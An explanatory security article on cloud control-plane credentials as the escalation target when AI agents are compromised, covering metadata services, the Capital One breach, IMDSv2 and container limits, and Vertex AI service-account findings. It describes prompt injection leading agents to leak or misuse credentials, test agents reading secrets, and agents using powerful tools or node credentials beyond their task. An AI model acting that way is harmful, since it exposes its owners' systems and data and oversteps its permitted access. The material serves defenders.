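# Cloud control-plane credentials as the escalation target when AI agents are compromised

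## What control-plane credentials are and why attackers want them

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. To start or delete a machine, or give a colleague access to it, the customer's staff or software sends a request to one of the provider's management interfaces. The provider carries out the request if it comes with a valid credential, a key or token that identifies the caller and so determines what the caller may do. Many companies now run AI agents in the same clouds. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step, such as reading a file, running a command or calling another service, and then takes that step. Like most programs in a cloud, it usually has its own credential. Anyone who gains control of the agent can use that credential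 to call the management interfaces, and may reach machines, databases and passwords unrelated to the agent's job.

Engineers call the management interfaces the control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the term to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules and the control plane creates and distributes those rules. In cloud services, creating a storage bucket (a container for files) is a control-plane action, and fetching a file from the bucket is a data-plane action. When a customer makes a single control-plane request for a new virtual machine, AWS finds a physical computer with room for it, allocates its network connection and disk, adds its firewall rules and generates credentials for it.

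The line between control-plane and data-plane calls is not always sharp. A request for a stored password returns data, as fetching a file does, but it belongs with the management calls when we judge the harm of a theft, because the password gives access to another system. The same token also often works on both planes, and its permissions determine which calls succeed.

### How a workload gets its credentials

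A workload is any program running in a cloud, an AI agent included. Developers could simply copy a key onto each machine, but they would then have to protect every copy and replace it whenever the key changed, and some machines start automatically with nobody there to hand them a key. Providers therefore offer roles. A role is a machine identity with a list of permissions, which a workload can act under; Google Cloud calls its equivalent a service account. On an AWS virtual machine the sequence, following AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, runs like this:

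1. An administrator creates a role and states which accounts or services may act under it.
2. The administrator lists the actions that the role allows and the resources on which it allows them.
3. The administrator attaches the role to a machine, at launch or later.
4. AWS issues a temporary credential for the role and makes it available at the metadata service, an address that only programs inside the machine can reach.
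5. The program fetches the credential and signs its requests with it.

A machine can have only one role attached, but many machines can share the same role. An attacker who steals the credential from the least important of these machines gets the same permissions as from the most important.

The credential is a few lines of text containing an identifier, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. AWS replaces it automatically, as AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes, and AWS's software libraries fetch it without the developer writing any code to do so. Google Cloud works similarly. Its libraries collect an access token from a metadata server that, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to service identity*, only workloads on Google Cloud can query. These tokens last a few hours at most, according to Google Cloud's *Token types*.

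Platforms commonly deliver credentials to a program through the metadata service, an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to the program when it starts), or a mounted file, which the program can read like any other file in its file system. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers (packaged programs) across a group of machines, commonly uses a mounted file. Programs in each pod, the smallest group of containers in Kubernetes, can read a token for the pod's service account at a known location.

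All three routes put the credential where any code running in the same environment can usually read it. Environment variables pass by default to every command a program launches, and any process on a machine can normally request the role's credential from the metadata service. Outsiders have also obtained credentials through servers that fetch web addresses on request, a weakness AWS addressed by redesigning the metadata service in 2019, after the Capital One breach.

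Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for permissions that a program holds merely because of where it runs. Goel (2026) bases an account of agent security on this idea in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, and describes an agent as four parts, (M, T, E, P): the model, the tools it can use, the environment in which the tools run, and the authority available there. Risk arises when P exceeds what the task needs and can be exercised through T, especially when text from strangers can influence which tools the agent uses. For example, an agent that summarises a code repository doesn't need access to the company's storage, but if it runs in a container that holds a storage credential, every command it launches has that access.

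### Why a stolen credential is worth having

Attackers want these credentials mainly because they usually work for whoever holds them. *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023), a guide to Google Cloud's tokens, describes them as bearer tokens that one program can forward to another. AWS callers instead sign each request with a secret key that they never send, but anyone who copies the whole set of credentials can sign requests too. AWS's documentation covers using them from outside the machine. The metadata service restricts where a program can collect the credentials, but by default there is no comparable restriction on where someone can use them.

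Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) points out that the management interfaces are on the public internet by design, so a thief can use stolen credentials from anywhere. Customers can limit where credentials work with a data perimeter, a rule that accepts a credential only if the request also comes from an expected account or network. Datadog, a monitoring company that studied thousands of its customers, found such rules at 55% of the AWS customers it examined, up from 40% a year earlier. That figure overstates the protection because Datadog counted any policy that contained one of the relevant conditions, and most of the policies covered individual storage buckets. Only 2.3% of organisations used the more common of the two mechanisms that can cover many accounts at once.

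A thief's calls also look legitimate. The control-plane log, the cloud's record of who called what and when, lists them under the role's name, alongside the real program's calls. The source address or the kind of call may reveal the thief, but only if someone has set up an alert for it. "They are not breaking in; they are logging in," said Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the incident-response team at Palo Alto Networks, in Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026).

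A thief with a valid control-plane credential doesn't need another software flaw. Breaking from one program into the next normally takes a new vulnerability each time, which the defender may have patched. Patching doesn't stop the thief from using the control plane to do whatever the credential authorises. The limits are the credential's permissions and its expiry time. A short lifetime reduces the damage, but less so against a fast intruder. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) summarises a case from CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

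Some credentials can be used to create others. Anyone with the right permission can create a long-lived key for a service account through Google Cloud's management interface, and each account can have up to ten. A caller may also be able to impersonate a service account and obtain short-lived tokens in its name. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for a service account* describes this normal administrative procedure. A thief who has done either no longer depends on the credential first stolen. Datadog suggests an organisation-wide block on the AWS action that creates access keys, to prevent people from making long-lived keys unintentionally, and this block would also hinder a thief.

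Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) cites data from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, showing that intruders got in through identity problems in 83% of the cases that involved major clouds and online business software in the second half of 2025. These problems include phishing by email and telephone (31% of all cases), abuse of a trusted outside company's access (21%), malicious insiders (7%), and stolen credentials, human and machine together (21%). The 83% is therefore a poor measure of how often thieves start from a program's role.

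The same report gives different figures for Google Cloud's own platform, where software vulnerabilities were the most common means of initial access, at 44.5%. Weak or absent credentials accounted for 27.2%, down from 47.1% in the first half of the year. The two sets of figures describe different victims, and both cover only initial access. An intruder who exploits a software flaw in a cloud program gains access to the environment where that program's credential is available.

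### What a thief gains from each permission

Permission lists contain hundreds of actions, but a defender assessing the damage from a theft can sort most of them into four groups.

Permissions to read data give a thief whatever files and records those permissions cover. That is often all the thief wants, since data theft was the aim in 73% of the cloud incidents in Google's report. Permissions to read secrets are more useful than their number suggests, because a secret store holds passwords and keys for other systems, some of them outside the cloud, and many of those keys keep working long after the temporary credential has expired. With permission to change running code, a thief can put new instructions into a program that runs under a different role, and so use that role's permissions too. Permission to grant permissions has no fixed limit, because its holder can add any that are missing.

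One theft in Google's report involved several of these groups of credentials. In 2025, attackers whom Google links with moderate confidence to the North Korean state got into the laptop of a developer at a cryptocurrency organisation. From there they entered the company's Google Cloud environment, probably through sessions that were already logged in. They changed the configuration of programs in the company's Kubernetes cluster so that new pods would install a backdoor at startup. They also altered the company's system for building and releasing software so that it wrote service account tokens into its logs, which gave them a highly privileged token without their having to grant themselves any permissions. They then found a database password in a pod's environment variables, used it to reset the login details of several valuable customer accounts, and withdrew several million dollars.

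As an example of the sorting, suppose a company runs an agent that answers customers' support tickets, and the agent's role has six lines.

| | The role may | Why the line is there | What it is worth to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read and update support tickets | This is the agent's job | Customers' names, complaints and contact details, and the means to send them false replies |
| 2 | Read files in every storage bucket | Customers attach screenshots, and "every" was quicker to write than the name of one bucket | Contracts, backups, anything the company stores as a file |
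| 3 | Read every entry in the secret store | The agent needs one password, for the mail service | Passwords for the payment provider, the databases and other systems |
| 4 | Call a hosted language model | The agent runs on it | Use of the model at the company's expense |
| 5 | Update the code of the refund program | A developer once let the agent correct the wording of an error message | The thief's own code, running with the refund program's access to payments |
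| 6 | Change the permissions of any role | The set-up script needed it on the first day | The whole account |

A thief would try line 6 first, and if it worked, the other five would hardly matter. If it failed, line 5 would lead to money and line 3 to passwords that outlast the agent's own credential. Criminals also want line 4, although it fits none of the four groups because calling a model reveals nothing about the company. CrowdStrike described intruders with administrator access to a cloud account who sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models within two minutes, at the victim's expense. Datadog adds that thieves resell such access and that some want it for distillation, the training of a cheaper model on a better one's output.

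The ranking is rough. If the tickets contain medical records, line 1 may do more harm than line 5. Still, the list shows where access is easy to reduce. The company could name one bucket in line 2 and one secret in line 3, and delete lines 5 and 6, and the agent would go on answering tickets as before. A thief would then get the tickets, the screenshots, the mail password and some free use of the model. That is still a serious breach, but narrowing the list enough to prevent it would stop the agent from doing its work.

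Lines like 5 and 6 are common. Unit 42 examined more than 680,000 cloud identities and found excessive permissions on 99% of them, according to Help Net Security. That figure counts access that had gone unused for 60 days, so it doesn't mean that 99% of roles are dangerous, but it suggests that people rarely remove permissions a role no longer needs. AWS offers a tool that reads the log of a role's past calls and drafts a list of only the permissions the role has used.

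### Three ways an agent falls into the wrong hands

In a prompt injection, an outsider can take over an agent by hiding instructions in text it will read, such as a support ticket, a web page or software documentation. The agent follows them as though its owner had written them. The attacker may have the agent send out its credential or make the damaging calls itself. In the second case, the credential never leaves the machine and the calls come from the usual address, so a data perimeter would not block them.

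Goel tested how readily this happens with a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had five tools, including a command line and a way to send web requests. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences. The agent behaved unsafely in 90% of runs where a repository file contained planted instructions. It did so in every run of the scenario about secrets in environment variables, and in every run where a script it executed sent secrets out. Simple countermeasures, such as removing the secrets from the environment, reduced the unsafe behaviour substantially. The results show that an agent can misuse its credentials even when all the software around it works correctly. They don't indicate how often deployed agents fail, because Goel tested only one model, with ten runs per scenario, in situations designed to bring out the problem.

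The attacker's own code can also run beside the agent. It may arrive in a software package that the agent or its developers installed, or through a flaw in another program on the machine. The model's good judgement offers no protection here, because the code reads the environment variable, file or metadata service directly. Datadog reports that Shai-Hulud, a family of malicious software that spreads through public packages, looks for cloud credential files, entries in secret stores and short-lived credentials in the metadata service. One variant also uses an AWS management interface to run commands on the victim's other machines. Datadog found that 60% of the organisations it examined were running packages less than a day old, which often left too little time for anyone to notice a hostile package before it ran.

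An attacker can also use an AI assistant's advice to get malicious code installed. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a case in which an intruder hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a package that the intruder had poisoned. Once installed, the package stole the developer's access tokens, which the intruder used to spread the Shai-Hulud worm through about 100 of the company's code repositories. This happened on a workstation, outside any cloud, but an agent that installs packages on a cloud machine is vulnerable to the same attack, which could also give the intruder access to the machine's role.

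Sometimes an agent misuses a credential without any attacker involved. When it meets an obstacle, it may look for a workaround, find a credential and use it for something nobody asked for. In another of Goel's scenarios, the agent needed only to read and write files, yet it used the command line in 40% of runs. This is much less serious than rewriting a company's permissions, but in both cases the agent uses the most powerful tool available. Prompt-injection filters and malware scans don't help here, because there is no injected text or malicious software to find. A narrow role limits the damage whether or not an attacker is involved.

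### Why agents raise the stakes

Attackers were stealing web servers' role credentials long before language models became useful. Datadog argues that AI has changed the speed and scale of cloud attacks but not their fundamentals. That seems right for the permission list, since line 6 in the example would be just as dangerous on a web server. The argument for treating agents differently is based on the work they routinely do.

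AI agents read text from strangers and act on it. An ordinary program treats a support ticket as data to store or display, but an agent reads the ticket to decide what to do next. Many agents also write and run code as part of their work, so an attacker who wants to run code does not first have to find a flaw, as they would with a web server.

Agents also pool permissions. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, describes one that reads performance figures from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket when something looks wrong and notifies the staff on call. Each of its four credentials may be suitably narrow, but whoever takes over the agent gets all four. The title refers to an old computer security problem in which someone without permission gets a more privileged program to act for them. Hartman has an interest as the designer of a credential broker, a separate service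 that holds the credentials so that the agent need not, but the danger of pooling does not depend on that proposal. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, which companies use to route requests to AI models and which therefore stores keys for many services. Hartman cites an estimate of 500,000 affected corporate identities.

An agent's needs also change from task to task. It may have to read a database in the morning and update a deployed program in the afternoon. A fixed role has to cover both, so it is too broad at any given moment even if every permission in it is justified. Hartman regards this as a basic limit of fixed permission lists. The problem is worst for general-purpose agents and much smaller for an agent that only answers support tickets, because an administrator can describe that agent's work in advance.

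In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which lists privilege first among the risks specific to agents. The agencies advise organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and ideally to use them only for low-risk tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. Some organisations fall well short of this advice. The security company Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that AWS's AI services could immediately assume.

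## The Capital One breach of 2019 and the redesign of the metadata service

In March 2019 an intruder took a role's credentials from a cloud machine through a misconfigured firewall and used them to copy personal information that Capital One, an American bank, kept in storage buckets on AWS. By Capital One's count, the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The largest part of the information came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019. AI played no part in the theft. In November 2019 AWS released a new version of the metadata service with protections against this kind of theft, and AI agents on AWS machines now run behind the same protections.

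### How the intruder got the credentials

*Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019) sets out the FBI's evidence against Paige Thompson, an engineer who had worked for AWS in 2015 and 2016. It describes three commands in a file on GitHub. The first obtained credentials for a role belonging to Capital One's web application firewall. The second used that role to list more than 700 storage folders and buckets, and the third copied the contents of those the role could read. Capital One ran the commands and confirmed that they worked.

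The complaint attributes the breach to a firewall misconfiguration but doesn't explain how a command from the internet could produce a role's credentials. Krebs on Security (2019), a news site about computer crime, reported that the intruder got the firewall to relay requests to the metadata service. Since the firewall was inside the AWS environment, the service returned the role's current credentials, as it would have for the firewall's own software. In this technique, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker who cannot reach an internal address gets a server that can reach it to send the request. In 2019 one plain request was enough, because the metadata service required no password or token.

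According to the prosecution's account in Seattle Met (2023), Thompson wrote a program that scanned AWS customers' servers for the firewall fault, so Thompson may not have set out to rob Capital One in particular.

The stolen credential led to a very large breach because of the role's permissions. Krebs on Security reported that the role could list and read every file in any bucket, which is far more than a firewall should need. Martini adds that the role did not normally list buckets, so Capital One could probably have removed that permission without affecting the firewall. The intruder would still have got the credentials but would have had much less to use them on. The bank did limit the harm by encrypting some fields or replacing them with meaningless stand-ins, including Social Security numbers. Dark Reading's *Capital One Breach Affects 100M US Citizens, 6M Canadians* reported that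 the breach exposed about 140,000 Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank accounts and roughly a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers.

Capital One learned of the theft on 17 July, 117 days after the intruder first copied data, when a stranger emailed to say that its data appeared to be on GitHub. The bank then found the intruder's calls in its own logs. No one had acted on them, although on 22 March the firewall's role had listed buckets several times, which it did not ordinarily do, and the requests had come through Tor, a network that hides a user's address.

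In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), Capital One's regulator, fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks effectively before moving significant operations to the public cloud, and for failing to correct the deficiencies in time (OCC, 2020). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2020), the regulator also found fault with the bank's network security controls and its measures against data loss. None of these findings concerned the design of the metadata service.

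### What AWS changed in November 2019

AWS called the new version IMDSv2 (Instance Metadata Service version 2). Its announcement, *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, doesn't mention Capital One and calls the old version "fully secure", but the first weakness it discusses is a misconfigured web application firewall.

Under version 2, a program needs two requests to get credentials. It first sends a PUT request, normally used to upload or store something, and receives a secret session token. It then sends a GET request, the type a browser uses to load a page, with the token in a header, a labelled line sent with the request. The token lasts up to six hours and works directly only from the machine where the session began. AWS designed the exchange to protect against four kinds of misconfigured or faulty software.

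The PUT request is meant to stop attacks through misconfigured firewalls like Capital One's. Such firewalls usually relay only common types of request, and AWS found that the vast majority of the other companies' firewall products it examined did not permit PUT. Capital One's intruder would therefore probably have failed at the first request, although AWS's analysis did not cover the bank's own firewall.

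A reverse proxy, which passes visitors' requests to servers behind it, can have the same fault. Reverse proxies normally add an X-Forwarded-For header, which records the visitor's address, and the metadata service does not issue a token for any request that contains this header.

SSRF also occurs in ordinary web applications, such as one that fetches a picture from any address a visitor supplies. An attacker who controls only the address cannot change the application's GET to a PUT or add the token header. Some flaws also give the attacker control of the headers, and then the PUT requirement and the secrecy of the token stop the attack.

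The last protection covers a cloud machine that someone has accidentally set up as a router, so that it forwards traffic between networks. Every internet packet carries a counter, called the hop limit, and each device that forwards the packet subtracts one. A device that brings the counter to zero discards the packet. Most packets start with a value such as 64, but AWS set the counter to 1 by default on the reply containing the token. The reply can reach a program on the machine itself, but the machine discards it if it tries to forward it anywhere else.

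Google Cloud and Azure use a simpler rule, requiring credential requests to include a fixed header whose value is publicly documented and the same for every customer. A tutorial on DEV Community explains that a fixed header stops a basic web proxy from constructing a valid request, but calls AWS's session token a much more robust defence. AWS's announcement makes the same argument, reporting that AWS found many SSRF flaws that let attackers set any header. AWS was comparing its own product with its competitors' and published no figures, but the reasoning is sound, since an attacker who can add headers can add the published one.

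None of this helps while a machine still accepts version 1, because an attacker can send the old plain request instead. AWS says customers get the full benefit only after disabling version 1. To help customers switch, AWS began marking each credential with the version that delivered it, so a customer can make a storage bucket refuse credentials obtained through version 1. It also began counting version 1 requests on each machine.

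### Why version 2 does not stop an agent that runs code

All four protections depend on the attacker being outside the machine and able only to get software on it to relay a request. Prompt injection and malicious packages make software follow the attacker's instructions inside the machine, where AWS meant the token exchange to succeed. A program there can start a session by requesting a token, without presenting a secret.

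The protection version 2 gives an agent therefore depends on the agent's tools. If its only web tool fetches pages by address, the agent is in much the same position as the Capital One firewall, and version 2 should stop it from getting credentials. If the tool also lets the model choose the type of request and add headers, the agent can ask for a token and then present it. An agent with a command line, like the one Goel tested, can do the same, as can any script it runs. In *AWS EKS vulnerability*, the engineer wcarlsen completed the exchange from an ordinary pod in a Kubernetes cluster on AWS and obtained working credentials for the node, the machine running the pod. AWS has also moved Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for hosting agents, to version 2, and the same limitation applies there.

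### What the hop limit does for containers

AWS chose a hop limit of 1 to contain misconfigured routers, but the limit also affects containers. A container usually has its own virtual network inside the machine, and the machine forwards traffic to it. Forwarding uses up a hop, so at a limit of 1 the machine discards the token reply before it reaches the container, and at 2 the reply gets through. Frichette, a cloud security researcher, points out that a limit of 1 keeps the reply from reaching Docker containers on the default network.

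In Kubernetes this can keep an agent away from the node's role. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* explains that each node in EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service, has permissions to start up, attach network interfaces and assign addresses to pods, and that pods should not normally inherit these permissions. Even if the agent's pod has a narrow role of its own, it can still obtain the node's role from the metadata service unless someone blocks it, according to AWS's *Identity and Access Management*. The value of the node's role varies. wcarlsen says nodes can very commonly download container images and read from AWS's Parameter Store, where some teams keep passwords. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* recounts how an AI agent used a node's credentials to reach the cluster's control plane in the Hugging Face intrusion of July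 2026.

Pods on the host network are the exception. They share the node's network connection, so the reply reaches them without being forwarded, even at a hop limit of 1. *ECS on EC2* (2025), by the security firm Latacora, found a wider gap in ECS, a separate AWS service for running containers. Latacora required version 2 of the metadata service with a hop limit of 1 on a machine, then tried to reach the service from containers in three network modes.

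| Container's network | Could it reach the metadata service? | How an operator can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual network inside the machine (the ECS default) | No | Version 2 only with a hop limit of 1, or a firewall rule on the machine |
| A network interface of its own (the mode AWS recommends) | Yes | A separate setting in the ECS software on the machine |
| The host network | Yes | No workable method, because the setting that blocks access also stops the container from using its own role |

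An operator who followed AWS's networking recommendation and relied on the hop limit would therefore have left the machine's credentials exposed. The usual cloud firewall rules, which filter traffic between machines, don't help either, because AWS supplies the metadata address from beneath the customer's network. Latacora also describes ECScape, an attack in which a container with few permissions uses the machine's credentials to pose as the ECS management software. AWS then sends it the credentials of every other container on the machine.

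### Blocking pods from the metadata service

For an agent that runs code, blocking pods from the metadata service is a stronger setting than requiring version 2. Any program can send the kind of request that version 2 requires, but a block depends on where the program runs. Code inside a pod cannot change that unless it breaks out of its container or has permission to create another pod with wider access. Hugging Face decided to block pods after its intrusion.

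AWS describes two ways to keep pods from getting the node's credentials from the metadata service. The operator can require version 2 and set the hop limit to 1, or apply a network policy, a Kubernetes rule about which addresses pods may contact. The first method needs both settings. With version 2 required and a limit of 2, a pod can still complete the token exchange, as wcarlsen did. With a limit of 1 and version 1 still enabled, a pod that gets no reply to its token request can fall back to version 1, which needs no token. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* recommends the network policy as a second layer. AWS also advises operators to keep untrusted pods off the host network, using checks that Kubernetes can run before it creates a pod.

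A block protects only the node's role. The agent's pod still holds the token for its own role.

### What breaks

Some software depends on the metadata service for ordinary information, such as which network it is on. After setting the hop limit to 1, wcarlsen found that the component that manages load balancers could no longer look up its network's ID, so an operator had to supply it by hand. Flux, a tool that updates software in a cluster, lost permission to read the company's container images until it had its own role. The storage driver logged an error and got the information from Kubernetes instead.

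A manual from the software company HCL covers a case in which the same driver's failed metadata requests leave pods waiting to start, and recommends raising the hop limit to 2. That gets the product running but again exposes the node's credentials to every pod on the node. A network policy that allows only the driver to reach the metadata service would be safer, though someone has to write and maintain it.

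Finding the software that still uses version 1 also takes work. AWS's count shows that a machine received version 1 requests but not which pod sent them. After a security test flagged its clusters, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, traced the calls with a tool that captures network traffic before it required version 2. Switching the metadata service off avoids the tracing but breaks more software. AWS advises against this on Kubernetes nodes because components such as the one that handles a node's shutdown rely on the service.

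### Current defaults

Seven years after the redesign, a machine on AWS may still accept version 1. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* shows that a machine accepts both versions if nobody has set a preference for it, the account or the system image. InfoQ (2023) reported in November that new machine types would accept only version 2 unless customers enabled version 1. Customers can now also require version 2 for new machines across an account.

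The hop limit has risen on some machines. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, machines that use the Amazon Linux 2023 image accept only version 2 but have a hop limit of 2, so that containers work. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* also recommends 2 for machines that host containers, while AWS's Kubernetes guidance recommends 1 for pods that don't need the node's permissions. The higher limit is for compatibility and the lower one for isolation, so a team that reads only the advice to use 2 will leave the node's credentials within reach of its agents.

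Some newer AWS services restrict containers' access to the metadata service by default. AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane* says that Auto Mode, the version of EKS in which AWS manages the nodes, allows only version 2 by default and sets a hop limit of 1, which blocks every pod outside the host network. Latacora found that ECS Managed Instances also block access by default for containers with their own network interface.

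Elsewhere, pods can often still reach the metadata service. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* lists the managed Kubernetes services of AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean among those that allow this by default. SecureLayer7, a security company that analysed the Hugging Face case, says such access is rarely deliberate. On Azure, Microsoft offers a block only as an optional preview feature, which it says is not meant for production use.

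## Google Vertex AI: agents that ran under the provider's own service identity

An agent that cannot reach its machine's role still has its own credential. On Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI models, Google chose that credential's permissions. Customers' agents hosted on the platform's Agent Engine ran under an account that Google had created, unless the customer specified another. In March 2026, Unit 42 reported that code inside an agent could obtain this account's credential and read every storage bucket in the customer's project, the unit in which Google Cloud customers group their resources.

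ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* reports that Google has since merged Vertex AI into its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Agent Engine is now called Agent Runtime. The security researchers use the older names.

### What the test agent could reach

In Unit 42's *Double Agents*, researchers built an agent with Google's Agent Development Kit, deployed it on Agent Engine, and gave it a tool that requested the credentials of the account it was running under from the metadata service. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool ran and the reply included an access token and the account's name. This required no software flaw. In The Hacker News (2026), Unit 42's Ofir Shaty calls such an agent a "double agent", one that seems to do its job while secretly working for someone else.

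In the customer's project, the token let the researchers list all the storage buckets and read every file in them. The support-ticket agent in the earlier example had the same permission because a developer took a shortcut, whereas Agent Engine granted it by default.

The token also gave access to Google's own resources. Agent Engine builds each agent's environment from container images (the packaged files from which a container starts) in private Google registries, and the deployment logs included the names of some of these. Unit 42 used the token to download images that form the core of the hosting software and that ordinary customer accounts could not open. It also discovered other images. Each agent runs in a separate project that Google manages, and the token gave access to the storage buckets in that project. One file in those buckets listed Google's internal projects and a restricted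 bucket.

Some of Google's controls worked. Unit 42 tried to open the restricted bucket but lacked permission. Google confirmed that the account cannot alter the production images, so an attacker with its credentials could not plant code in other customers' agents that way.

Unit 42's experiment did not demonstrate its conclusion that an attacker could use an agent to compromise an entire Google Cloud environment. The storage permissions it lists are read-only, so a thief could not use them to grant new permissions, although a bucket might well contain a password or key that would allow this. The researchers also wrote the hostile agent themselves, but they point out that developers share ready-made agents, so a company could deploy a hostile one without knowing it. Goel's tests suggest that a prompt injection might also make an ordinary agent with a command line reveal its token, but Unit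 42 didn't try this.

### Accounts that Google creates and manages

Google's services act on a customer's resources through service accounts called service agents, which are unrelated to AI agents. According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, Google creates a service agent at some point after a customer activates and uses a service that needs it, and automatically grants it any associated role. Google lists nine service agents for Vertex AI, six of which have a role on the whole project.

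Google grants the role before it can know which buckets a customer will use. Making it project-wide is convenient because the service then works with any bucket, and the customer has nothing to set up.

Google Cloud does not let customers attach service agents to ordinary virtual machines, so programs there get their credentials from accounts that the customer controls. On Agent Engine, however, Google attached a service agent to an environment that runs the customer's code, including any third-party packages and tools. This gave code that Google had not written permissions that were reasonable for Google's own software.

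Customers can change a service agent's roles, but Google's console shows these grants only if an administrator ticks a box. Google also warns that changing the roles of the service agents behind its virtual machines can cause outages, and advises customers to avoid doing so where possible.

Agents share the Agent Engine account, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, so its permissions are hard to narrow. If one agent reads invoices and another reads medical records, the account needs access to both, and whoever takes over either agent can read both. Google Cloud acknowledges in its guide to training and serving models that adjusting a service agent's permissions may not give customers the fine control they want.

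### Users who could borrow a stronger account

Two months before Unit 42's report, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber obtained the same account's token by starting from an ordinary user's login. In *Double Agent*, they examined how much a user with few permissions could gain.

Shparaga and Hasson found that a user with permission to update an agent could add code to one of its tools, and they hid theirs in a currency conversion tool. When someone next used the tool, the code ran on the agent's machine and could collect the default account's token. The user didn't need access to the company's storage to make the update, because Agent Engine accepted the new code from a public bucket in any account. The token, however, could read every bucket in the project, and it also gave access to the agents' chat sessions and stored memories. The permissions the researchers list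 include changing sessions and memories, so a thief may also have been able to alter what other agents remembered, although the researchers describe only reading.

Their other finding concerned Ray, a software library for spreading AI work over many machines, which Google offers on Vertex AI. A user with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could click a link in Google's web console to get a command line with full administrator rights on the main machine of a Ray cluster. From that machine, the user could collect a token for another Google-managed account, the Custom Code Service Agent, and use it to read and change data in storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

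Unit 42 had reached the Custom Code Service Agent by a different route in 2024. In *ModeLeak*, which The Hacker News (2024) covered that November, a user with only the permission to create custom training jobs could run code under this account. The account could create, read, change and delete any storage bucket in the project and open every BigQuery table. The researchers also deployed a hostile model and found that the account serving it could copy every other model deployed in the project, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. These files hold what a customer's training data added to a general model, and Google's console did not let users export them.

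Google fixed both of the 2024 problems, but researchers kept finding ways to reach the same accounts. Shparaga and Hasson reached the Custom Code Service Agent through Ray 14 months later. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), another Unit 42 report, published in June 2026, describes reaching the model-serving account through a flaw in the software that developers use to upload models. The account's token could still read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project and list the names of all BigQuery datasets and tables in the customer's own project. Google's repairs to the upload software in March and April 2026 closed Hadad's route but did not change what the account could access.

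### How scopes and roles combine

A Google access token also has OAuth scopes, which limit the APIs it can call. (OAuth is a widely used standard for giving programs limited access.) A call succeeds only if the account's roles allow it and the token's scopes cover it. Google Cloud gives the example of a virtual machine whose account has an administrator role for stored files but whose storage scope is read-only. By default, programs on that machine can read the files but not change them.

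The Vertex AI findings include cases where the role was the limit and cases where the scope was.

| Call made with the token | Does the role allow it? | Does the scope allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Engine's default account reads a customer's file | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| Agent Engine's default account opens Gmail or Google Drive | No | Yes | Fails |
| The Ray cluster's account changes a file in storage | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
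| The Ray cluster's account requests a token for another service account | Yes | No | Fails |

The scope on the Ray cluster kept a thief from using the Custom Code Service Agent's permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts and moving on to those accounts. On Agent Engine, the default scopes included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. Only the missing role permission kept a thief out of the company's email and documents. If an administrator later gave the shared account access to a Drive folder for one agent, the scopes would not stop the other agents from reading it.

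Unit 42 recommends keeping scopes as narrow as the work allows. For virtual machines, Google instead recommends setting one broad scope that covers all of Google Cloud and using roles to limit access. It describes scopes on virtual machines as a legacy method and notes that they don't apply to calls made through gRPC, an alternative protocol for reaching its services. Google's advice makes sense where customers write narrow roles, because managing scopes as well adds another chance for error. But Agent Engine had a broad default role, and its scopes went beyond the one Google recommends, which doesn't cover Gmail or Drive.

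### Google's position

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", though it passed their report to its product team to decide whether to change anything. Google's position is partly defensible for Agent Engine, because anyone who can replace a program's code can use its permissions on any platform, and customers who know this can restrict who may update agents, as Shparaga and Hasson advise. But customers also have to know what the agent's account can do, and Google had chosen both the account and its permissions. The position is much harder to defend for Ray, where a role named Viewer led to administrator rights on a machine.

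After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses and recommended that customers supply their own service account. It also changed the deployment process in the Agent Development Kit, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Unit 42 reports no reduction in the default account's permissions.

### One identity for each agent

A custom service account lets the customer decide what the agent may do. The customer creates the account, gives it a role for basic use of the platform and any other permissions the agent's code requires, and names it when deploying the agent. The person deploying the agent also needs permission to use that account, a step that Google's instructions for the default account do not include. The invoice agent could have an account that opens only the invoice bucket. Someone who stole its token would get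 the invoices and the platform's basic functions, but not the medical records.

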